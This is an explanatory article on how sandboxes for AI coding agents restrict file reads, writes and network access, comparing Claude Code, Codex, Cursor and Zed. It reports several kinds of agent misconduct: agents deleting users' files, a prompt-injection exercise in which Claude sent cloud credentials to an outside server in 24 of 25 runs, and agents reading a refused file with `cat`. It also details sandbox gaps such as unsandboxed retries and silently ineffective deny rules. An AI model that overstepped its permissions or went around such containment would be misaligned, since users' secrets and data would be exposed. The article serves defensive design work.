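# Read rules and write rules in sandboxes for AI agents, and what each protects

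## What does a sandbox around an agent's commands restrict?

An AI coding agent uses a language model to do software work on someone's computer. It reads and edits files, and it runs shell commands, the typed instructions developers use to compile code, run tests and install packages. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and the agent in the Zed code editor. A sandbox limits which files a command may read, which it may write and which network hosts it may reach. The operating system enforces these limits on the command and on every process it starts.

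By default, sandboxes usually restrict writing more than reading. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex's default settings let it read files almost anywhere on the machine but write only inside the folder where the user started it, with no internet access. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox and Zed's *Sandboxing* describe much the same defaults. Under these rules, a command can read a private key in the user's home directory but can't alter it.

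### From the model's request to a running process

The model usually runs in a data center and produces only text, so it never acts on the computer directly. A program called the harness acts on that text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools, then waits for a reply.

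*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model replies with a structured request for the tool named "shell", giving the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file) and the directory to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which can then request another command. The loop ends when the model answers with an ordinary message. A single task can take hundreds of rounds.

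Whatever a command prints therefore goes to the company that hosts the model. Anthropic says in its guide to isolating Claude Code that prompts and the files Claude reads are sent to the model provider with or without a sandbox.

When the harness starts `cat`, the operating system creates a process and assigns it to an account, normally the user's. File access depends on the account, so the process can open any file the user can open. Any program it starts, called a child process, gets the same rights. `cat` starts none, but a build or a test run may start dozens, most of which neither the user nor the model named.

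### What a command can touch without limits

Without a sandbox, Codex "can do everything the user can do," in Wiesen's words. It can read the user's documents and stored passwords, change the settings of other programs, empty the home directory and send data to any server.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Bad writes made up 44% of the cases, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. Harm outside the project folder occurred in 42% of the cases. One agent wiped a whole drive. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell treats an unescaped tilde as shorthand for that directory. Among cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible,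 40% could not be recovered.

Security engineers sort such harms by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that only the intended people and programs have access to a file's contents. Integrity means that files change only in ways their owner intends. (Many textbooks put deletion under a third heading, availability; here it counts as a loss of integrity.) Read rules protect confidentiality, and write rules protect integrity. Network rules also help protect confidentiality, since a thief has to get the secret off the machine.

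Sorted this way, 83% of the cases damaged integrity and 17% damaged confidentiality. The confidentiality share is probably too low, because people notice when a folder is missing, but copying a key leaves no visible change. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, the victims who never found out had typically lost credentials, and those cases came to light only because security researchers reported them.

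The harm can come from three sources. The most common is a mistake by the agent, with no attacker involved. In 130 of the 290 reports, the model took an action the user didn't want, such as deleting files it should have archived or searching the whole home directory for a file in the project.

The next is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in text the agent reads steer it against its user's wishes. Zhong and colleagues found 21 such reports, with the instructions in project files, GitHub issues and web pages. The text can also come through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with a request to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside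 server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Checking the agent's actions against the user's instructions would not have caught this, because the user had supplied the request.

The last risk is malicious code in a dependency, a package of other people's code that the project uses. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, the ordinary command for compiling a Rust project. One dependency contains a build script that reads the user's SSH key (a file that logs its owner in to other machines) and changes the user's shell configuration. The model has made no mistake and nobody has deceived it. A better model would not prevent the harm, because a developer who ran the same command would suffer it too.

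A sandbox handles all of these alike. The operating system checks each attempted access against the rules, regardless of the reason for the attempt.

### Permission rules judge the request, sandboxes limit the process

The harness can also check a tool call against permission rules before anything runs. A permission rule determines whether the harness allows the call, refuses it or asks the user, based on the tool, the command text or a path. This works reasonably well for built-in tools, such as one that reads a single named file, because the harness carries out the operation itself and its effect is known exactly in advance.

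A harness can judge a shell command only by its text. A rule against deleting files with `rm` still leaves `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete them. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules for shell commands in Codex, spread over 4,700 lines of code, but even extensive rules are limited because a command's text doesn't determine its effect. No filter would object to `cargo build`, for example, though it can run arbitrary code from a project's build script. In 52 of the reports, a filter judged a command by its wording and got the effect wrong. In 77, the shell offered a way around a rule on a built-in tool, such as when the read tool refused to open a file and the agent printed it with `cat`.

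To sandbox a command, the harness asks the operating system to start it with reduced rights, using Seatbelt on macOS or, in many products, bubblewrap on Linux. Every child process inherits these limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's limits. If any process tries to write to a forbidden file, that one operation fails with an error such as "Operation not permitted", whether the process is `rm` or a Python script four levels down the process tree. The harness passes the error back to the model like any other output.

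In the `cargo build` example, the build script cannot change the shell configuration, because the configuration lies outside the project folder. But the script can read the SSH key unless someone has listed the key as off limits.

Neither control replaces the other. A sandbox doesn't check whether a permitted action is sensible, so an agent can still delete every file in the project it is working on. A sandbox can also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues classified 41 reports as "sandbox misfit", including cases where sandboxes blocked test suites and builds and cases where they left valuable files exposed.

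### What the sandbox leaves out

A sandbox around an agent's commands restricts less than a sandbox around the whole agent. In Claude Code, it is off until the user turns it on. The table shows what this kind of sandbox does and doesn't restrict in two products once it is on.

| Part of the agent or editor | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their child processes | Inside | Inside |
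| Built-in file tools | Outside, under permission rules | Outside, under permission rules |
| Built-in web-fetching tool | Outside, under permission rules | Subject to the sandbox's host limits |
| Language servers (helpers that analyze code for an editor) | Outside | Outside |
| Commands with approval to run unsandboxed | Outside | Outside |

If a Claude Code user marks a file as unreadable in the sandbox settings, `cat` can no longer open it, but the built-in Read tool still can. A permission rule that denies reading blocks both, because Claude Code also merges those rules into the sandbox's configuration.

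Claude Code also leaves local tool servers and hooks outside its sandbox, so both run with the user's full access. A tool server is a separate program that offers the agent extra tools, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed moment, such as before each tool call. Codex's sandbox doesn't cover MCP tools either, and Bolin writes that they must enforce their own guardrails. Zed excludes its git client, the user's ordinary terminal tabs and any external agents running in the editor. These exclusions matter even when the excluded program is trustworthy, because it may later run a file that a sandboxed command wrote.

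Users can also grant exceptions to the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may request the same command again with a parameter that switches the sandbox off. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed" and decides whether to allow it. But if a permission rule already allows the command, the retry is approved without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed an entire interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything. A user with such a rule may believe that the sandbox contains every Python script, when a script that fails inside it can run again outside. Claude Code has a strict setting that turns the retry off. Its auto mode, in which a second model reviews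 actions in place of the user, sets aside the broadest of these rules.

Zed lets the user approve an unsandboxed run once, for the rest of a conversation or permanently. Commands can also run unsandboxed by accident if bubblewrap is missing on a Linux machine. Claude Code runs them anyway by default, and Zed may do the same with a warning in the output. To put the file tools, tool servers and hooks behind the same boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox.

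### Approval fatigue

Vendors adopted sandboxes largely because the older safeguard, asking users for permission, became less effective with repeated use. Claude Code originally allowed reads and asked before every write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic recounts that within weeks, users were paying less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, a problem known as approval fatigue. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, Wiesen writes, its users could either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access with no oversight.

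Anthropic's usage data from 2026 show that users approved 93% of permission prompts in one report and 97% in a later one. These rates alone prove little, since most requests are harmless and should be approved. The August 2026 report includes better evidence from an experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result in support of auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the low stakes don't explain the decline, since they were the same throughout each session.

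Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, offers habit, fatigue and the pressure to keep work moving as explanations for repeated approval besides growing trust, so it would be a mistake to treat the survey result as a sign of trust.

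A sandbox lets the harness skip most permission prompts. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without a prompt, and the harness asks the user only about those that need to go beyond them. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland at Cursor, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures aren't comparable, because one counts prompts and the other counts stops in a different product.

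Both measure interruptions, not attacks stopped. A sandbox that allowed everything would score even better, because no command would ever need to leave it. Automatic approval spares users interruptions, but according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), it keeps an agent within bounds only when the sandbox is configured correctly.

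## How do the two rule models decide what a command may read or write?

A sandbox policy for files can be described as four lists of paths, which Claude Code calls `denyRead`, `allowRead`, `allowWrite` and `denyWrite`. Commands may not read paths covered by `denyRead`, except those covered by `allowRead`. They may write to paths covered by `allowWrite`, except those covered by `denyWrite`. An entry for a directory covers everything beneath it. Codex and Zed arrange their rules differently, but the same four lists help to compare them.

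Let D be the set of paths denied for reading, R the set reopened, A the set allowed for writing and C the set closed again. Then:

- A path is readable if it is outside D or inside R.
- A path is writable if it is inside A and outside C.

A command can read any path except those in D that are not also in R, and it can write only to paths in A that are not also in C. If all four lists are empty, it can read everything and write nothing. If nobody thinks to list a file, a command can therefore read it but not write to it.

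The usual names for the two models can mislead readers about unlisted paths. The read model is called "deny-then-allow" because its listed exceptions come in that order, first the denials and then the reopenings. A command may read any unlisted path, even though the name suggests that reading is denied by default. The write model is called "allow-then-deny", and it blocks writes to unlisted paths even though its name sounds permissive.

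### A worked example

Suppose a developer called Ana keeps a project in `~/proj`, a folder in her home directory. The project has a file named `.env`, which holds the passwords her program needs. It also has a directory of git hooks, scripts that git runs automatically at moments such as a commit. She sets these rules:

- Deny reads of `~` and `~/proj/.env`, and reopen `~/proj`.
- Allow writes to `~/proj`, and close `~/proj/.git/hooks`.

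| Path | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| `/usr/bin/python3` | Yes: no read entry covers it | No: outside the allowed set |
| `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | No: inside `~` | No: outside the allowed set |
| `~/proj/main.py` | Yes: inside the reopened `~/proj` | Yes: inside `~/proj` |
| `~/proj/.env` | No, if the narrower entry wins | Yes: inside `~/proj` |
| `~/proj/.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Yes: inside the reopened `~/proj` | No: closed again |
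| `/srv/backup/id_ed25519` | Yes: no read entry covers it | No: outside the allowed set |

The last row is a backup copy of the SSH key in the second row. Ana denied reads of her whole home directory, which is more than most users do, but a command can still read the key because her rules apply to locations and the copy is stored elsewhere. She didn't need to think of `/srv` to block writes there.

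Under these rules, a command can't read `.env` but can overwrite it, because reading and writing have separate lists. To protect the passwords from damage as well, Ana has to add the file to the closed set.

### When two entries cover the same file

The read result for `.env` doesn't follow from the definition above. The file is in D because Ana listed it, and in R because it lies under `~/proj`, so the definition makes it readable, which is the opposite of what she wanted. Overlapping entries need a precedence rule, and there are three obvious candidates.

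If the harness lets reopenings always override denials, as the definition does, Ana can reopen her project but can't keep any file in it private. If denials always override reopenings, `.env` is safe, but the agent can't read `main.py` or anything else in the project, because the denial of `~` overrides the reopening of `~/proj`. A third rule is to follow the entry with the longest path among those that cover a file, and to apply the default if none does. This is the only one of the three that gives Ana both results she wants. For `main.py` the longest path is `~/proj`, which is reopened, and for `.env` it is `~/proj/.env`, which is denied.

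Claude Code has used more than one of these. In May 2026, Anthropic told users that `allowRead` takes precedence over `denyRead`. By October, Anthropic was saying that the narrower path applies when read rules overlap, which gives the opposite result in a case like Ana's.

Anthropic's *settings reference* ties part of the change to version 2.1.236. Before that version, Claude Code on macOS reopened any file that matched a wildcard denial if a broader `allowRead` entry covered it. So if Ana had written her denial as `~/**/.env` to catch such files in every project, her agent could still have read those in the project she had reopened. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (2026) appeared on July 21, and Anthropic's October text already refers to version 2.1.285, so version 2.1.236 came out between late July and October 2026. The date is less clear for exact paths such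 as `~/proj/.env`, but the reference mentions only wildcards on macOS, which suggests that exact denials already took precedence by then.

In September 2026, the University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing*, a guide for its own users, still gave the old rule that `allowRead` beats `denyRead`. A reader who believed it would have thought a carve-out like Ana's was impossible. The reverse mistake is worse, because someone on an old version who reads the new documentation will assume that a secret is hidden when it isn't. A quick way to check is to put a dummy value in a file that should be hidden and ask the agent to print it with a shell command.

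The harness checks Claude Code's permission rules in yet another order, with deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules. Anthropic states that specificity makes no difference, so a broad denial can't have exceptions. Claude Code also copies the paths from `Read` deny rules into the sandbox's `denyRead`, where the narrower path wins. The same deny rule can therefore have a different effect in the sandbox than in the permission system. If Ana denies `~` with a permission rule and reopens `~/proj` in the sandbox settings, a Python script can read `main.py`, but the built-in Read tool should refuse to.

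### One list instead of four

Codex keeps its read and write rules in a single list. In its newer configuration format, permission profiles, which is still in beta, each path gets one of three values: `read`, `write` or `deny`. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines `write` as including read access and `deny` as blocking both. When entries overlap, the narrower one applies. If two entries name the same path, `deny` takes precedence over `write`, and `write` over `read`.

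Under Codex, one cell of Ana's table changes. Denying `~/proj/.env` blocks writes as well as reads, so a command can't overwrite the passwords either. However, Codex can't make a file writable but unreadable. Few people will need that, though it might suit a log that commands should add to without seeing earlier entries.

A single list in which the longest matching path takes precedence can also alternate between writable and closed directories more than once along a path. OpenAI's developers test Codex with a writable directory `/repo`, a closed subdirectory `/repo/a` and a writable subdirectory `/repo/a/b`. Codex allows writes to `/repo/a/b`. The two-set definition of writability can't express this, because `/repo/a/b` lies inside the closed set and nothing reopens a closed path.

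Codex treats unlisted paths differently depending on the profile. Its built-in `:workspace` profile lets commands read the whole disk. A custom profile that starts from nothing allows only the reads and writes it lists, so its author must add a `read` entry for the root directory to let commands read everything. The deny-then-allow model is therefore one of many policies a profile can express, using a single broad `read` entry with denials beneath it.

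Precedence rules don't apply to some protected paths. In Claude Code, no `allowWrite` entry can permit writes to the protected settings and hook files inside a project. In Zed, git's own data stays read-only even if the user approves unrestricted writes. In Codex, by contrast, a profile can explicitly override the protection on the `.codex` settings directory.

### Where the entries come from

Before the harness can apply precedence, it has to collect the entries. These can come from separate files for a developer's personal settings, the project's settings, and settings imposed by an employer. Claude Code merges each list across these files instead of letting one file replace another. Besides the paths from `Read` deny rules, it adds paths from `Edit` allow rules to A and paths from `Edit` deny rules to C.

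Merging is harmless for D and C, since a longer list of denials only narrows access. It is riskier for A and R, because a project's settings file can add entries to both. A newly downloaded repository may therefore widen the sandbox meant to contain it. Administrators can prevent this for reading with a setting that accepts `allowRead` entries only from the employer's file. Several other settings make Claude Code ignore a repository's entries, but some of them first appeared in version 2.1.285.

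Codex lets a higher-ranking configuration file add to a profile or replace entries in it. But profiles don't combine with the older `sandbox_mode` setting. If any configuration file Codex loads contains that setting, Codex normally follows it and ignores the default profile, including its `deny` entries, even if the user added the profile later.

The spelling of a path can change its meaning as well. Anthropic documents several cases:

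- A single dot in `allowRead` means the project's root if the entry is in the project's settings, but `~/.claude` if it is in the user's settings. If Ana had written a dot instead of `~/proj` and saved the entry in her user settings, sandboxed commands couldn't read her project.
- `/tmp/build` is an absolute path in the sandbox lists. In a permission rule the same text is relative to the project, and an absolute path needs two slashes.
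- Square brackets can act as a wildcard. Web projects often have directories with names like `[slug]`, and an `allowRead` entry for `./app/[slug]` also opens `app/s`, `app/l` and any other path named with one of those letters.
- Before version 2.1.224, a denial written as `~/.aws/`, with a slash at the end, could leave the files beneath it open to reading and writing.

Most of these mistakes produce no error message. The user will notice the first one because commands fail when they try to read the project. The last two cause no failures but leave files accessible that the user believes are blocked.

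### What the products allow by default

The table compares the rules that apply when a user turns on the sandbox and configures nothing else. For Codex, it describes the `:workspace` profile.

| Product | Readable | Writable | Read-only inside the writable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nearly the whole disk, including credential files | The working directory, a temporary directory for the user and any directories the user has added | Its own settings, git's hooks and configuration, shell startup files and some others |
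| Codex | The whole disk | The workspace roots and the system's temporary directories | `.git` and `.codex` |
| Cursor | Most of the disk | The workspace and temporary directories | Its own settings |
| Zed | Most of the disk | Open project directories and a temporary location | All git data |

Every row follows the same pattern, and the differences are mostly in the last column. Zed and Codex block writes to the whole `.git` directory, so a sandboxed `git commit` fails, because git has to update its index and references there. Claude Code blocks writes only to the hooks and the configuration, so commits work. Git also lets a developer check out one repository into several folders, called worktrees, which share the `.git` directory of the main one. If the agent works in a worktree, this shared directory is outside the project, but Claude Code still allows writes to it so that commits work,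 again except for hooks and configuration.

The tools differ widely in how much control users have over reading. Claude Code and Codex let users deny reads of any path. The permanent sandbox permissions that Zed describes cover network hosts, write paths and running without a sandbox, but none of them blocks reads of a path. In the notation above, a Zed user can enlarge A but has no setting for D.

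On a Mac, Zed gives each conversation its own temporary directory. On Linux, it gives each command a new, empty `/tmp` and discards it afterwards, so temporary files don't carry over from one command to the next. If the user approves unrestricted writes, the command gets the machine's real `/tmp` instead, including any files other programs keep there.

### Seatbelt: the last matching clause decides

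These lists take effect only when the harness translates them into something the operating system enforces. On a Mac, that is a Seatbelt profile, a text made of clauses that allow or deny an operation on certain paths. When a process tries to open a file, the system applies the last clause in the profile that matches both the operation and the path.

Ana's policy looks roughly like this, leaving out everything that isn't about her files:

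```
(allow file-read*)
(deny  file-read*  (subpath "/Users/ana"))
(allow file-read*  (subpath "/Users/ana/proj"))
(deny  file-read*  (literal "/Users/ana/proj/.env"))
(deny  file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/proj"))
(deny  file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/proj/.git/hooks"))
```

`subpath` covers a directory and everything beneath it, and `literal` covers exactly one path. A request to read `.env` matches all four read clauses, and the fourth denies it. A request to read the key in `/srv/backup` matches only the first clause, which allows it. The read and write models differ only in their defaults, which are the first and fifth clauses.

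Seatbelt goes by the order of the clauses, not the length of the paths, so `.env` would be readable if the third and fourth clauses changed places. Whoever writes the profile therefore decides which rule takes precedence. If a harness writes all its denials before its reopenings, `allowRead` wins. To make the narrower path win, the harness has to sort the clauses from broadest to most specific. A source code comment in *clash 0.6.1*, a Rust package that generates Seatbelt profiles, describes this order.

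To open `/Users/ana/proj/main.py`, many programs first look up each parent directory, `/Users` and then `/Users/ana`. Seatbelt checks each lookup separately, and permission for the project doesn't cover its parents. A profile that denies the home directory and reopens a project inside it can therefore break programs that use only the project's files. The package prevents this by adding a `literal` read clause for each parent directory. This clause doesn't let a command read the files in the directory, although it may let the command list their names.

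Real profiles are much longer than the one above. The security company NCC Group prints Claude Code's profile in its white paper on coding agents, in an appendix of about twenty pages.

### Bubblewrap: later mounts cover earlier ones

On Linux, bubblewrap uses mounts to give the command its own arrangement of the file system, rather than checking each request. A mount attaches a directory tree at some path and hides whatever was there before. Other programs on the machine keep the ordinary arrangement.

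For Ana's policy, the harness could start a command like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --tmpfs /home/ana \
      --bind /home/ana/proj /home/ana/proj \
      --ro-bind /dev/null /home/ana/proj/.env \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/proj/.git/hooks /home/ana/proj/.git/hooks \
      --remount-ro /home/ana \
      python3 main.py
```

The first line mounts the entire disk read-only, which gives open reads and closed writes in one step. The second puts an empty file system over the home directory, so the SSH key disappears from view. The third brings back the project, this time writable. The fourth covers `.env` with the system's null device, which contains nothing. The fifth mounts the hooks over themselves, read-only. The sixth makes the empty home directory read-only too, since otherwise a command could write files there that vanish when it ends. (A working command would also need its own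 `/dev` and `/proc`.)

On Linux, one result differs from the table. The rules allow a command to overwrite `.env`, but it can't, because the file is masked and the write goes to whatever covers it instead of the original. Masking a file blocks both reads and writes to it, while Seatbelt controls the two separately.

The order of the mounts matters, as the order of clauses does in Seatbelt. If the harness hid the home directory after restoring access to the project inside it, the project would be hidden too. Codex had trouble with such cases. Its Linux code mounts the disk read-only and layers the writable directories on top, imitating its Seatbelt rules. A change recorded in OpenAI's *linux sandbox*, the part of the Codex source code that does this, corrected the order so that closed parent directories are mounted before the writable directories inside them. A further fix dealt with `/repo/a/b`,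 the directory reopened inside a closed one. Once an empty file system covers `/repo/a`, `/repo/a/b` no longer exists and bubblewrap has nothing to attach the mount to, so Codex now recreates the directory first.

The same tool can also deny reads by default. When a policy restricts reads, Codex starts from an empty file system instead of the full disk and adds read-only mounts for the permitted directories, including system paths such as `/usr` and `/etc`.

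Bubblewrap can't apply a pattern because mounts need real paths. Seatbelt can, so Codex on a Mac turns a denial of `**/*.env` into a regular expression that the system checks at each access. On Linux, according to notes in *linux sandbox* on a later change, Codex searches for matching files before the command starts and masks each one it finds. This search can be slow in a large project, so a setting limits how many levels deep it goes. With a limit of 3, a `.env` file further down stays readable. Files that appear after the search aren't masked either, which is one of several reasons it is hard to keep a file secret from an agent with a shell.

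Claude Code has similar limits on Linux. Wildcards work in all four of its lists on a Mac but in fewer places on Linux. On Linux, an `allowWrite` entry also has no effect if its directory doesn't exist yet, so the user has to create the directory first.

### Landlock: grants without exceptions

Landlock is a part of the Linux kernel that lets a process restrict itself and its children without setting up new mounts. The process declares which kinds of access it wants to restrict, such as writing or creating files. The kernel then refuses them everywhere except beneath directories where the process has explicitly allowed them. Kinds of access that the process doesn't declare are unaffected.

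This suits the default policy of coding agents well. To let a command read everything but write only in `~/proj`, the harness declares the write operations, leaves the read operations undeclared, and adds one grant for `~/proj`. The sandbox then blocks writes everywhere else without further rules.

A grant covers everything beneath its directory, and the kernel adds grants together, so no rule can make an exception to another. If `~/proj` is writable, a second rule that grants only read access to `~/proj/.git/hooks` changes nothing, because the first already permits writing there. Applying a second set of restrictions on top of the first doesn't help either. Both sets must then permit an access, but the second also consists of grants, so to protect the hooks it would have to grant everything except them, which is the original problem.

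A policy might allow a command to read everything except `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`. A grant for the root directory would include the key, so the harness has to grant every entry in the root directory except `/home`, every entry in `/home` except Ana's, every entry in her home directory except `.ssh`, and every entry in `.ssh` except the key. If those directories hold 20, 1, 60 and 5 entries, excluding one file takes 19 + 0 + 59 + 4 = 82 grants. If Ana later creates a file directly in her home directory, the command can't read it because it has no grant, even though the policy was meant to allow every file except the key.

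Even this workaround fails for writing, because commands need to create new files at the top of `~/proj`. That requires a grant on `~/proj` itself, which also covers the hooks. With Landlock alone, the harness must either block commands from adding files there or let them replace the hooks.

In Landlock, allowing access to only one directory takes a single rule, but allowing everything except one file takes a long list that goes out of date. Codex therefore uses Landlock only as a fallback, and only if the policy also fits Codex's older, simpler model without a change in meaning. It automatically uses bubblewrap for policies with read-only or denied parts inside a writable directory.

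### When the system can't enforce a rule

Enforcement can fail in two ways. The sandbox may not start, either because bubblewrap is missing or because the machine blocks the kernel feature that bubblewrap relies on. Recent versions of Ubuntu block this feature unless the administrator installs an exception. The sandbox may also start but be unable to apply a particular rule.

In the first situation, Claude Code and Zed prioritize completing the task and may run the command unsandboxed, as described above. Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit at startup instead. If the startup check passes but the sandbox then fails to initialize, the session continues and Claude Code refuses each command that should have been sandboxed. As an exception, sessions in environments that Anthropic hosts can start anyway with a warning, but they then don't apply the user's file and network rules.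 Zed won't use the older version of bubblewrap that runs with administrator rights, because the model's output would influence the arguments of a privileged program.

Codex is stricter. OpenAI writes that Codex refuses to run a command if the Mac's sandbox can't enforce the selected policy. On Linux it refuses combinations of rules that the available mechanism can't express, which can happen inside containers that block bubblewrap and leave only the fallback. On Windows Codex has two sandboxes. The stronger one runs commands under separate accounts with fewer rights. The weaker one can't enforce every exception inside a readable or writable directory, so Codex refuses policies with exceptions that it can't enforce. Codex also doesn't start the sandbox if the tool that searches for wildcard matches is present but fails, because some of the masks could be missing.

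That strictness stops some commands from running, and a user in a hurry may respond by turning the sandbox off. But without it, a deny rule can have no effect, which is harder to notice than a grant that has no effect. If an `allowWrite` entry has no effect because the directory is missing, a command fails and the user investigates, but an ineffective deny rule doesn't make anything fail. On Linux, for example, an `Edit` deny rule in Claude Code doesn't restrict sandboxed commands if it has a wildcard in the middle of the path. The warning about this appears in one tab of the `/sandbox` panel, which a user has little reason to open while the agent is working normally.

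## Why are reads open by default and writes closed?

When Ana runs `python3 main.py`, Python opens many files besides `main.py`. It loads shared libraries from the system directories, its own standard library, the packages her project imports and the certificates it needs to check a website's identity. Their locations depend on how she set up her machine, and nobody, including Ana, has a complete list of them. If she installed Python through a version manager, for example, the whole interpreter is in a hidden folder in her home directory.

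Commands write to very few places, mostly the project and a temporary directory. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that refuses any read or write its user hasn't granted. `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` ran in it unmodified, and the main adjustment was to grant each tool its temporary directories. Anthropic names `kubectl`, `terraform` and `npm` as commands that may have to write outside the project, but a user can typically allow this by adding an entry or two to the write rules for each command.

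Closing writes therefore requires a user to list only a few exceptions, while closing reads requires a much longer list that differs between machines because developers use different tools. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, a guide from the software company makandra, recommends closing the home directory and then reopening 13 paths, including version managers for Ruby and Node, a cache of test browsers and a second project.

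Denying reads by default is easy when a sandbox can work out which files a program needs. Deno, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript, denies both reads and writes by default. According to its documentation, a program can still load its own modules without permission, because Deno follows the import statements and allows every file whose path it can work out from the code. Files in the project's `node_modules` folder are also readable. A harness can't do the same for a shell command, which may start any program in any language. An agent's shell commands mostly start other programs, and Deno's limits don't extend to programs that a script starts. The documentation warns that permission to start them "essentially invalidates" the sandbox.

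### What happens when someone forgets an entry

If an entry is forgotten or has no effect, the default applies. If Ana forgets to grant write access to her package manager's cache, the next installation fails and she adds the directory. If she forgets to deny reads of a file containing a database password, nothing fails and any command can read the file.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a principle called fail-safe defaults, which it credits to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system should refuse any access that hasn't been explicitly permitted. A designer's mistake then tends to block something that should be allowed, and users quickly notice. If the system instead allows everything except what is listed, a mistake tends to allow something that should be refused, which can go unnoticed in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder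 added that in any large system, people will fail to think carefully about some of the objects. A sandbox that leaves reads open by default violates this principle, even if it follows the principle for writes by keeping them closed.

A made-up example shows how quickly small omissions add up. Suppose a machine has 20 locations that hold secrets, and the user remembers to list each one with a probability of 0.95. If the omissions are independent, the probability that the list is complete is

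0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

In the other 64% of cases, at least one secret stays readable. To have a 95% chance of a complete list, the user could overlook only about one location in 390. These numbers are illustrative and assume that each miss is independent of the others. A user who copies a good published list will get many entries right together, and if a single cause decided all 20, the chance of a complete list would be as high as 95%. In either case, the user would miss an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 location. A real list also has to grow as new tools store new credentials.

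The same arithmetic applies to write grants. If Ana's work needs 20 writable directories and she has a 95% chance of remembering each one, her first list has only a 36% chance of being complete. But she discovers each omission the first time a command needs the directory, so her list improves with use. Ordinary use doesn't correct a deny list this way, and a test with a dummy value covers only the paths she has already thought of.

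On its own, this argument would also favor closing reads, since a forgotten read grant usually causes an error too. But many programs treat a missing configuration file as normal. For instance, a company might use `~/.npmrc` to point npm at its private package registry. If a sandbox hides that file, npm falls back on the public registry without reporting an error. Still, the visibility of errors mainly explains why writes are closed. Reads are left open because closing them would require a long list of grants.

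Closing writes by default doesn't rule out silent mistakes either, because a grant that is too broad causes no failures. If Ana tires of errors and makes her whole home directory writable, every command works, but any of them can now change her shell's startup scripts.

Inside a writable directory, the write model also relies on a list of exceptions, so it shares the weakness of the read model. A command can change any path that nobody thought to list. Claude Code's list of protected paths includes files and folders named `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` at the top of the project, because they would turn the project into what git calls a bare repository, with settings that git might then obey. Few users would have thought of that, and no error would have told them. Anthropic writes this list and can extend it for every user at once, but it supplies no such list of credential files, so each user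 has to write the read exceptions from scratch.

### Which rule stops which harm

The table shows how the usual defaults apply to Ana's machine. Reads are open, writes outside the project are blocked, and network access is limited to hosts she has approved.

| Harm | Rule that stops it | Active by default? | Can Ana undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command deletes her photos | Closed writes outside the project | Yes | Yes, if she has a backup |
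| A command deletes her project's source files | None, because the agent needs to edit them | No | Partly, if git's history survives |
| A command adds a line to her shell's startup script | Closed writes outside the project | Yes | She can remove the line, but not the effects of running it |
| A command sends her SSH key to an attacker | A read denial, or a network rule that blocks the attacker's host | Only the network rule | She can replace the key, but not reverse what the thief did with it |
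| A command prints a customer's file | A read denial | No | No |

To steal the key, an attacker has to send it to their own server, which the domain allowlist may prevent. But the customer file leaves the machine as soon as a command prints it, because the harness sends the output to the model provider. The allowlist doesn't affect this transfer because it applies only to sandboxed commands. This transfer may be a breach, depending on what Ana has promised her customer.

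Still, there is a good reason to guard writes first. *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, points out that a program can't leak a secret without reading it, but can corrupt data without reading anything. A bad write does its damage at once, while a read is only the first step of a leak, and another rule may stop the next step. According to Anthropic's documentation, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys if there were no network limits, and could tamper with the system to gain network access if there were no file limits. In a default sandbox, then, files stay confidential mainly because of the network rules. Saltzer and Schroeder call this goal confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data.

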